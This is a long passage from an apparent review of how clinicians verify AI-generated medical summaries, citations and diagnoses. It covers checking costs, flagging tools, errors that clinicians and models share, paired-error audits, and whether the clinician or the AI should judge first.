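Verification burden is a plausible explanation. A doctor who has just examined a child can recognise an invented symptom from memory. But if the original note says "PE", which can mean physical examination or pulmonary embolism, the draft shows only the expanded term. The doctor has to go back to the note, find the abbreviation and work out what its writer meant. The wrong expansions may also have looked so natural that nobody thought to check them, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

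The missed errors may not have mattered much. Researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final doctor-facing records as seriously consequential, and families understood the instructions equally well in both groups. Clinicians may have let some errors through because they were harmless. Still, errors remained even though clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so here too an edit did not prove that someone had checked the draft thoroughly. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find the errors that reviewers leave in.

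### When a check is worth its cost

A clinician who decides whether to check an output is comparing a small, certain cost with a large, unlikely loss. In the simplest model, the check pays when

p × q × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the output is wrong;
- q is the chance that the check finds the error, if there is one;
- L is the loss avoided by finding it;
- c is the cost of the check.

Suppose 2% of a tool's outputs are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and each error found saves the equivalent of 200 minutes of a clinician's time. These numbers are invented, and measuring harm to a patient in minutes is crude, but it allows us to compare that harm with the time spent checking. Checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 200 = 3.2 minutes per output, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, the limit falls to 48 seconds.

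A check that often misses errors is also worth less time. Only 54% of the students who read the right page rejected the false alert. If q is 0.54 and the error rate is 2%, the limit on checking time is about 2.2 minutes.

Better tools make checking seem less worthwhile, which can cancel out their benefit to patients. Suppose a check takes two minutes and preventing an error is worth 200 minutes of clinicians' time. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, checking is worthwhile, so clinicians check all 10,000 outputs, catch 160 of the 200 errors and miss 40. The hospital then buys a tool that is wrong only 0.5% of the time. Checking is no longer worthwhile, so clinicians stop, and all 50 errors reach patients, ten more than with the old tool. On these figures the change is still efficient overall, because clinicians save 20,000 minutes and the ten extra errors are equivalent to a loss of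 only 2,000.

The patients harmed by those ten errors might not agree, because clinicians spend the time checking while patients bear most of the loss. If a clinician took account of only a tenth of the loss, L would be 20 minutes and the limit at a 2% error rate would be 19 seconds. Few clinicians would discount patients' losses that heavily, but a doctor with a full waiting room knows that every minute spent checking one patient's summary is taken from another patient's appointment. Clinicians who miss errors will also tend to underestimate p, and so check less than their own values would justify.

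*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of realistic error rates. Doctors compared 450 consultation notes, written by 18 versions of an AI system, with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. About 1.5% of the sentences in the notes had no basis in the transcript. Some of these, 0.65% of all sentences, could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At the 0.65% rate, and with the invented values for q and L, each sentence would be worth checking for up to about a minute. One of the better versions made only one serious error of this kind in 25 notes, which would lower the limit to about 13 seconds a sentence, though one error is too few to establish a rate.

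Serious omissions were more than three times as common as serious inventions (286 versus 84), and finding them takes more reading. The average note had 29 sentences, and the average transcript had 110. A doctor looking for invented statements can start from each sentence of the note, but one looking for omissions has to go through the transcript or remember the conversation well.

### Three questions about a generated answer

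When a language model answers a medical question and cites its sources, a clinician can check the answer partly or fully. Ashoo, an emergency physician, divides a full check into three steps: determining whether the source exists and contains the claim, whether the model interpreted it properly, and whether the conclusion follows for this patient.

Suppose a tool recommends a blood thinner for an 80-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and cites a trial. The doctor can look up the trial and find the sentence that reports fewer strokes, but has to read further to learn whether the drug beat a placebo or the standard treatment, and whether the trial excluded people as old as this patient. Even if the drug beat the standard treatment and the trial included people her age, the doctor still has to check her medical history, because the bleeding stomach ulcer she had last month could make a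 blood thinner unsafe for her.

Looking up the source can take longer than the whole check is worth. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested how well language models cited evidence on rare neuromuscular diseases in 36 clinical scenarios. None of the four standard models gave a relevant identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave references as an author and a year. A PubMed search for one of these, "Wolfe et al., 2016", returned more than 600 results, and finding the right paper took an estimated two to five minutes per claim. The cost model's limit for an entire check was 3.2 minutes.

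A reference to a real article that doesn't support the claim can waste more time than an invented one, because the reader has to open the article to find the problem. *Med-V1* (2026) asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to answer 40 medical questions with citations in several common styles. Depending on the style, 45% to 53% of its citations led to a real article that didn't even partially support the claim.

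A bad reference isn't a reliable sign of a bad answer either. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam. The model scored higher than the average senior trainee but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, and it did so with right answers as well as wrong ones.

The same problem arises when checking whether the model interpreted a source properly. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two older models to judge the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials, a standard part of reviewing medical evidence, and compared the judgements with those of expert human reviewers. They then had GPT-5 search the trial reports for passages that supported each judgement. It found support for only 60% to 65% of the judgements.

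Ashoo cites this result as a sign of how much validation AI conclusions need, but unsupported judgements weren't necessarily wrong. When the grades were collapsed into two categories, the models agreed with the experts in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of bias. (The abstract gives 90% to 98%, but the detailed results include lower figures.) GPT-5 agreed with the experts on the overall verdict for every trial, yet the reports supported only about 63% of its verdicts. A reader checking the reports would therefore have found no support for more than a third of these correct verdicts.

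The support rate also depended on which model did the checking and how much text it was given. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the five passages that best matched each judgement, and support fell substantially when they gave it fewer. Some of the missing support was therefore probably elsewhere in the report. Support was also lower when a weaker model did the checking. Doctors would face a similar problem, because a claim they can't find backing for in two minutes might be wrong or might need a longer search.

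Ashoo regards the last question, whether the conclusion follows for this patient, as the most demanding, since the recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is sound. That is true when the answer depends on weighing several conflicting studies, but the question can also be the quickest of the three to answer. The doctor who knows about the ulcer can reject the blood thinner without reading a trial report, and Adam Hart saw from the dialysis catheter that the sepsis protocol was wrong for his patient. Clinicians probably do best to check the advice against the patient first, since they have information the tool lacks, and turn to the literature if the advice still seems right. Researchers have hardly tested how well doctors spot a wrong conclusion when all the citations are accurate.

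### Designs that make checking cheaper

Designers can do little about the harm from a missed error (L), and a lower error rate (p) makes people check less. They can reduce the time a check takes (c) by putting the evidence where the clinician is already looking, and raise the chance that it catches an error (q) by making mismatches easier to see. Cutting a check from 3.2 minutes to 20 seconds makes it worthwhile at an error rate of 0.2% instead of 2%, using the same invented values for q and L.

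The simplest approach is to show the source next to the output. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports that a cancer dashboard's summaries sometimes invented values, confused dates or misread whether a task was finished. The dashboard's developers now display the data behind each summary alongside it. This should make an invented value easy to catch, but clinicians still have to search for the relevant line if the block of data is long. Linking each sentence to its line in the record would remove that search, although it can't reveal what the summary omitted.

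Quoted passages reduce the work further because the reader doesn't have to open anything. A computer can also confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, so the clinician doesn't have to answer the first of Ashoo's questions. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 language models could supply such quotations. Each model received 222 invented questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant sections of clinical guidelines, and was told to attach an exact quotation to every claim.

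All but three small models attached genuine quotations to at least 90% of their claims, but the quotations often covered only part of the claim. A sentence might name a drug, a dose and a group of patients, while the quotation mentions only the drug. The best models fully backed 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims but fully backed only 37%.

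Zhang and colleagues found most of the missing evidence by searching the same guideline sections for better quotations, which raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully backed to 85%. The fault is therefore probably fixable, but until then a partial quotation could do harm, because a busy doctor who sees that the drug matches may assume that the dose does too. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the quotations. They included no clinicians as users, so the effect on checking time and error detection remains unknown.

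Another approach is to highlight the sentences that clinicians most need to check. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built software that marks up a medical summary after another model has written it. A language model scores every sentence in the summary and in the source record. The software then puts red flags on summary sentences that seem unsupported, and blue flags on record sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. The researchers set the score cut-offs for flagging using documents with known errors. In the main tests, they aimed to leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average, and to leave an unsupported sentence unflagged in no more than 15% of documents.

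Sentences that the software flags in red are much more likely to be unsupported than the rest. In one set of hospital-stay summaries, 6.1% of sentences were unsupported. The software flagged 13.5% of all sentences, including 86% of the unsupported ones, so about 39% of the flagged sentences were unsupported, compared with about 1% of the others. A check that isn't worth doing on every sentence could easily be worth doing on the flagged ones.

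The blue flags help much less when the record is long. For one hospital's discharge summaries, the source records averaged 359 sentences, and the software flagged 236 of them, so a doctor would still have to read two-thirds of the record to find out what is missing. For short documents, such as radiology reports, the software flagged only about a quarter of the sentences.

Bedi and colleagues also measured what happened when clinicians used the flags, which few other developers have done. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50% to 79%, and reviews took no longer. The 79% appears to include omissions that the software flagged, whether or not the clinician would have noticed them. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose from 50% to 60%, which may be due to chance because there were so few reviews.

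Flags are also decision support, so clinicians may rely on them. The students in the prescribing experiment were less likely to look up a dangerous drug when the prescribing software failed to warn them. Readers may likewise skim sentences without a red flag. On 46 documents that clinicians had annotated, the flagging software caught 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported, and a reader who trusts the flags is unlikely to find the other 12%. A fair test would compare how many of the errors the software misses clinicians catch with and without the flags.

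A fact-checking program can also do the comparison itself. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that breaks AI-written clinical text into single facts and compares each with the patient's electronic record. A program can check every sentence of every document, whereas a person gets bored. But it can only test whether the text agrees with the record. Annie's false diabetes diagnosis entered the London man's record, so a later summary that repeated it would have passed such a test. The nurse who questioned the diagnosis could check it with the man himself. A checking program may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks, especially if the two are built alike.

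### When checking repeats the work

Ashoo asks why a physician would use an AI at all if checking its conclusion means reading the studies, interpreting them and reaching a conclusion of their own.

For some tasks, checking the output properly takes nearly as much work as doing the task. To be sure that a summary of a long record is complete, a doctor has to read the record, and could then write the summary with little extra effort. The time saved may also be small. *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ready-made drafts reduce burnout but save barely three minutes per note, so a check of 3.2 minutes would use up all the time saved.

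The cost model can show when such a tool is worth having. The table gives the net benefit per note, in minutes, of a tool that saves three minutes of writing. As before, each uncaught error counts as a loss of 200 minutes, and a check is assumed to find 80% of errors.

| Share of notes with an error | No check | 3.2-minute check | 30-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.7 |
| 0.5% | +2.0 | −0.4 | +2.3 |

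At an error rate of 2%, the tool does more harm than good unless the check is quick. At 0.5%, it is worth using even unchecked, and requiring the slow check would turn that benefit into a loss. The quick check is the best option in both rows, but the table assumes that it finds as many errors as the slow one. A design that only encouraged clinicians to glance at a source would miss more errors than the slow check.

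The table also leaves out errors in notes written by people, which makes the tool look worse by comparison. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that these notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI-written notes in their own study averaged 0.4 invented statements and 3.8 omissions. If a tool makes no more serious errors than the doctor would have, patients are no worse off even when nobody checks the draft.

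Checking an answer can be far less work than producing it. A doctor might need weeks to think of Addison's disease but can confirm it with a test. Checking is harder when no such shortcut exists, as when a clinician must verify that a summary is complete or that a recommendation follows from many conflicting studies.

Some sentences also deserve more checking than others. A wrong dose has a much larger L than a wrong account of how the patient travelled to the clinic. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reported that 42% of summaries written by GPT-4, now an old model, contained invented information, but that the average error scored only 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm. Inventions and inaccuracies were most common in the treatment plan section, where Asgari and colleagues also found the most serious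 inventions, so a doctor with one minute to check a summary could reasonably spend it on that section.

Omissions in the emergency summaries were concentrated in the patient's history and physical examination. The doctor who saw the patient may remember enough to notice them without opening the record. A doctor who takes over the next morning has no such memory and will find the same summary much harder to check.

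## Case difficulty and errors that clinician and system share

A check can be quick and still fail because the case is hard. A radiologist needs only seconds to compare an AI's "no cancer" result with the mammogram, but is unlikely to catch the error if the AI has missed a kind of tumour that radiologists also tend to miss.

### What makes a case hard

A case is hard for clinicians if many of them get it wrong unaided. It is hard for a particular version of a model if that version tends to get it wrong. It is ambiguous if experts with plenty of time and all the available information still disagree.

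Cases that are hard for clinicians may not be hard for a model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary care cases of varying complexity. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right 64% of the time on the simplest cases and 37% on the most complex. A clinical AI system called Doctorina fell only from 84% to 80%, though the most complex group had just 15 cases. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* found nearly the opposite for diseases of the mouth. Experts diagnosed 89% of the easy cases correctly, while the AI diagnosed 43% to 68%, depending on how the researchers worded the request. On the harder cases, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

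Treatment decisions are often ambiguous. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked five intensive care specialists to rate 14 to 16 possible treatments for each of six complex patients with sepsis. For every patient, the panel thought at least three treatments were likely to help. Other physicians, working without AI, chose an average of nearly eight different treatments per patient.

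A very sick patient isn't necessarily a hard case. Sivaraman and colleagues also tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations looked better than what the doctors had done. That advantage held up in patients with high scores for severity of illness, but it disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely.

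Researchers have to measure case difficulty without using the answers of the reader they are testing. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study that classed findings as ambiguous when the radiologists and the AI disagreed. If an AI is plainly wrong about an easy X-ray, this method makes the X-ray look ambiguous and the AI's error seem more excusable.

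### Where a second reader helps

A clinician and a model can both be right about a case, both be wrong, or disagree with only one of them right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which all these combinations can be counted. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI assistant called CORA, and could change their own answers. The table is calculated from the published counts.

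| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (shared success) | 473 | 467 |
| Only the physician wrong (clinician-only error) | 171 | 110 |
| Only CORA wrong (model-only error) | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong (shared error) | 44 | 0 |

A second reader can help only when the two readers disagree. After seeing CORA's answer, physicians corrected 110 of the 171 errors that only they had made, and they kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where only CORA was wrong. When both were wrong, physicians never reached the right answer. Shared errors made up 20% of the physicians' mistakes before they saw CORA's answer and 34% afterwards, because CORA had helped them correct many of the others.

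Shared errors also limit how well physicians can catch the model's mistakes. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians' own first answers were right in only 48 of those. Even physicians who never deferred to CORA would have had the right answer for only about half of its errors. In practice, a doctor can reject wrong advice without knowing the right answer, for example by ordering a biopsy, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow this.

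If the two had made their errors independently, there would have been about 27 shared errors instead of 44.

### Why errors coincide

Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical software safer, some had several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, assuming that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program, which then ran on a million random inputs. Individually, 23 of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as overlooking one way in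 which three points can lie on a line.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that if some inputs are harder than others, programs tend to fail together even when different people write them separately. They illustrated this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so two independent coins would both land tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 26%, the average of 16% and 36%. In general, the excess equals the variance in difficulty, so it disappears only if every input is equally hard.

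The effect can be much larger in medicine. Suppose that a clinician and a model are each wrong about 5% of easy patients and 40% of hard ones, and that one patient in ten is hard. Each is then wrong 8.5% of the time, and independence predicts that both will be wrong about 0.72% of patients. The actual figure is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.4² = 1.8%

which is two and a half times as many.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same pool of programmers, so an input that was hard for one was hard for the other. A clinician and a model learn in different ways and may find different patients hard. The general formula is

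shared error rate = (clinician's error rate × model's error rate) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the same patients tend to be hard for both, and negative if patients who are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the model's hard patients in the example were an entirely different tenth from the clinician's, the two would be wrong together about only 0.6% of patients, which is fewer than independence predicts. Theory alone can't tell a hospital which situation it is in.

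### The paired-error audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure the overlap in errors on their own cases before they adopt a language model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without the AI. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and reviewers score both against a standard chosen in advance. Each case goes into one of the four groups in the table above. The hospital then repeats the exercise with clinicians using the model, since their errors may no longer be independent of the model's once they see its answers.

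Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with invented numbers. In 1,000 cases, there are 80 clinician-only errors (8.0%), 60 model-only errors (6.0%) and 15 shared errors (1.5%). The clinicians are therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71%

of cases, or about seven in 1,000. The 15 shared errors are 2.1 times that number. As an example of a threshold, Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might turn down a tool whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

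Few hospitals could review enough cases to pass such a test. The whole confidence interval has to lie below the threshold. In a 1,000-case audit, that means finding no more than two shared errors, when chance alone would produce about seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that if a clinician's and a system's errors were independent, the pair would have only a 3% chance of passing with 1,000 cases, and a 60% chance with 20,000. They recommend that a hospital whose interval includes the threshold review more cases or restrict how it uses the tool. Errors that cause serious harm are even harder to study. If they occur in 1% of cases, a hospital has to review 1,000 cases to expect ten of them.

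The ratio may also be the wrong thing to test. In the example, clinicians working alone would be right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong (80%), compared with 90.5% of all cases. The overlap weakens their check on the model but leaves most of it intact. Now suppose a better model is wrong in only ten cases, and clinicians are also wrong in five of them. Chance predicts about one shared error, so the ratio rises to more than five. The better model therefore fails the test by a wider margin, although it has a third as many shared errors.

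This could easily happen, because developers may fix the easier errors first and leave those in cases that everyone gets wrong. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but can make the versions less diverse. The number of shared errors, and the harm they do, would be a better basis for the decision than the ratio. Amoei and colleagues partly address this by also requiring the model to be accurate and recommending a separate, stricter limit for cases involving serious harm.

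The framework is conceptual, and Amoei and colleagues have not tried it in a hospital. They know of no published audit that gives all four counts for a language model and the clinicians at the site that plans to use it.

### How much the errors overlap

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of physicians' errors with those of language models. The study used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, and had five models, all now old, list up to five diagnoses for each case. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. Zöller and colleagues emphasise how diverse the errors were, and combining one physician's list with one model's produced better results than either alone.

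The same figures also show that physicians' errors overlapped with the models'. Physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases but in 62% to 70% of those that a model had missed. The overlap was largest for the most accurate model, as would be expected if the cases that better models miss are harder. Groups of five physicians missed 22% of cases, and the models got only 17% to 32% of those right. However, the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, so physicians and models probably both had higher error rates than they would in ordinary practice.

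When a physician and a model were both wrong, they often gave different diagnoses. Disagreement can therefore be a sign that a case is hard, even when neither is right. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a second clinician who has not seen either opinion. A second language model would probably be less useful, because the models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong.

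Some cases seem to be hard for both clinicians and AI systems. In the primary care comparison, all five AI systems misdiagnosed the same eight of the 150 cases, and every physician who tried them also got seven of those eight wrong. Doctorina, one of the five systems, missed 27 cases. At least one other model had the right diagnosis in 19 of them, but adding more models would not have helped with the eight that all five missed. When every physician and every system disagrees with the reference diagnosis, the reference diagnosis may itself be wrong.

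In breast screening, AI has somewhat more trouble with cancers that radiologists find hard, but it can still detect most of them. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. About a quarter of the cancers had been visible at an earlier screening, but both radiologists had missed them. The better model detected 83% of these and 90% of the rest. It also did worse when two experts disagreed about where the tumour was (91%, compared with 96% when they agreed almost perfectly).

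Newer mammography studies suggest that radiologists and AI also have separate weaknesses. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a 2026 pilot study with 30 cases, the AI did poorly on seven cases and most radiologists were wrong about six. Only one case was in both groups, about as many as expected by chance. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the radiologists had missed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 for those the radiologists missed. The study included only cancers that one of them caught, so it can't show how many both missed.

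The overlap was much stronger in a study of brain scans, *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*. The original radiology reports had missed 54 of 3,623 strokes. Strokes that the researchers classed as challenging made up 26% of all strokes but 70% of those misses. The AI missed 4% of strokes overall, but 20% (11 of 54) of those the reports had missed.

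The table gives rough figures calculated from the published results. In the mammography row, "wrong" for the radiologists means they missed the cancer at the earlier screening.

| Study | Clinicians wrong, all cases | Clinicians wrong when the AI was wrong | Shared errors compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zöller and colleagues, written cases | 49% | 62% to 70% | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Jiang and colleagues, mammograms | 25% | 35% | 1.4 times |
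| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 29% | 48% | 1.6 times |
| *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* | 1.5% | 8% | 5 times |

All four pairs would exceed the example threshold of 1.2. The stroke pair would exceed it by the most, but a human check would also help most there, because the radiologists' reports had identified about 92% of the strokes the AI missed. In dermatology, the physicians' own answers were right in only about half of the cases CORA got wrong.

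### Wrong advice on hard cases

To find out how case difficulty affects whether clinicians catch errors, researchers would have to give them easy and hard cases, with right and wrong advice on each. Sivaraman and colleagues came close with an experiment on 228 US critical care physicians, but they used only complex cases. Each physician chose treatments for four to six patients whose treatment options the expert panel had rated. The AI's advice was often poor, and physicians who always followed it would have chosen one of the panel's top-rated options only 32% of the time.

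Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose a top-rated option 56% of the time, compared with 47% for unaided physicians, a difference that could be due to chance. Some followed bad advice. Physicians picked the exact treatment the AI recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% when they hadn't seen it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But others seem to have used poor advice as a starting point and chosen a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different plan for vasopressors. These were far more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away.

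A few participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". So wrong advice may sometimes lead a physician to a better decision on an ambiguous case. The experiment had no easy cases for comparison, so it can't show whether physicians are more likely to follow wrong advice when a case is hard.

Clinicians are probably less able to catch a system's errors on difficult cases. In Gaube's study, physicians did worst with wrong advice on X-rays where the abnormality was in a place that readers often overlook. In the stroke study, readers found all the easy strokes with or without the AI, but on challenging cases its help raised the share they found by 21 percentage points. Clinicians have the most to gain from advice on cases they can't solve alone, where they also have the least basis for judging it.

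If so, seniority should help mainly with cases that are hard for juniors and easy for experts. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The benefit of experience may take a long time to appear. When the AI was wrong in the Dratsch mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists were right most often, but moderately experienced ones were right only 25% of the time, hardly more often than inexperienced ones.

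*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, suggests that experienced doctors may be better at telling good advice from bad, not just more distrustful of AI. On its index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the tool is misleading people, medical students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. The experienced doctors were also less likely than students to keep their own wrong answers when the AI was right (0.68 compared with 1.1). If they had simply distrusted the AI, they should have been more likely to keep them.

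The evidence on seniority is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 11 studies of whether expertise affects how clinicians act on AI advice. Four found that experts followed the advice less often than novices, and seven found no clear relationship. Differences in case difficulty might explain some of this, since experts would have little chance to do better in a study made up of cases that baffle everyone.

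### When the model fails on an easy case

Models also make mistakes on cases that most clinicians find easy. In the 2026 mammography pilot, the AI gave a probability of only 0.45 to a cancer that 97% of the readers identified. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of breast screening, describes a study in which the AI missed seven cancers. Six appeared as spiculated masses, a classic sign of cancer in which lines radiate from the centre of the mass. However, all six women had dense breast tissue, which can hide tumours from people too.

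Clinicians should be good at catching such errors, and some evidence suggests that they are. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease). At least five radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76, mostly because the AI had missed a fracture. But this count leaves out any AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

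Clinicians can also abandon a correct answer because of a system's advice. In the dermatology experiment, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only CORA was wrong. Their decision seems to have depended largely on whether CORA's error looked well supported. When physicians judged that none of its cited sources backed the wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only eight of 23. These numbers are small, and some of the questions were probably difficult for the physicians. Those who were unsure of their answer may have been more willing to believe that a source contradicted it.

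Readers in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* accepted the AI's error in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it gave a false alarm. The misses they rejected often involved a conspicuous abnormality, such as a stomach that was invisible or far too large. But conspicuousness can't fully explain which errors they caught, because problems with the heart's ventricles were prominent among both the errors they rejected and those they accepted. The readers also performed fairly poorly without the AI, so they may have made some of the same errors on their own.

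An absurd error is easy to catch only if someone looks at the case. The AI in the stroke study missed about 145 strokes, but the radiologists who originally read the scans had reported roughly 134 of them. If a hospital let that AI clear scans without a human reading, a radiologist would have found most of the strokes it missed.

A hospital could make a similar mistake by concentrating human attention on cases that look hard. Amoei and colleagues recommend that reviewers focus on rare, atypical or urgent cases and on signs of trouble in the model, such as answers that change from one run to the next. A confident, consistent error about a routine patient would meet none of these criteria. Their plan covers this gap by having a clinician record a judgement on every case before seeing the model's answer.

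## Who judges first, forced reflection and warnings of uncertainty

Clinicians who record a judgement before seeing a model's answer can compare the two. Hospitals could require this order, or they could show the model's answer straight away, have the clinician critique it, or show it only for certain patients. The choice affects which errors the clinician is likely to catch and how long each case takes.

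### Four ways to order the work

| Workflow | What it should help with | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician sees the case and the advice together | Noticing things about the patient that the clinician would have overlooked | Usually the least |
| The clinician decides, then sees the advice | Noticing the tool's errors, because a difference between the two answers stands out | A full unaided assessment of every case |
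| The system answers, then the clinician critiques it | Verifying, because the clinician has to go through the system's reasons | Reading the answer and responding to it |
| The clinician sees advice only on selected cases | Verifying and overruling, because there are fewer outputs to examine | Little on most cases, more on the selected ones |

Showing the AI's advice with the case is quick, but clinicians never find out what they would have thought without it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, suggests that anchoring on an AI's answer may grow stronger under time pressure.

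Clinicians who decide before seeing the tool's output already have an alternative to it, which may make the tool easier to overrule. Patients may also prefer this order. In one experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician made an independent assessment before looking at its output.

A clinician who critiques the system's finished answer pays attention to its reasons but starts from its view of the case. Having clinicians review only selected cases saves the most time, but nobody will catch an error in the others.

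### What changes when the clinician decides first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested two of these workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The gap came almost entirely from findings that weren't urgent.

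On the findings where experts most often agree, radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's rejected 66% of its wrong results and 6% of its right ones. Those who saw the AI's results from the start rejected 62% and 4%. Answering first therefore seems to have made radiologists readier to disagree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong (d′, a measure of that ability, was about 2.0 for those who answered first and 2.1 for the others). The differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, answering first would improve accuracy only with an AI that is wrong more than a third of the time. This one was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

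The radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were on most measures. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A disagreement is most useful as a warning if it leads someone to look again, and in this study it seldom did. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 rehabilitation doctors, argues that advice given after a doctor has decided makes a contradiction more obvious, and that senior experts may feel that this threatens their authority.

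Answering first did not take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though individual radiologists varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### A randomised trial of the order

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared 70 US physicians who answered either before or after seeing advice from a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven of them saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggestions for next steps before giving their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system along with the case, and then kept or revised them. The system could also show both groups a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and critiqued each one.

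Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16).

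Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the physician did. This difference was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra minute or so per case is small for a hard diagnosis, but it would add up for a radiologist who reads a hundred films a day.

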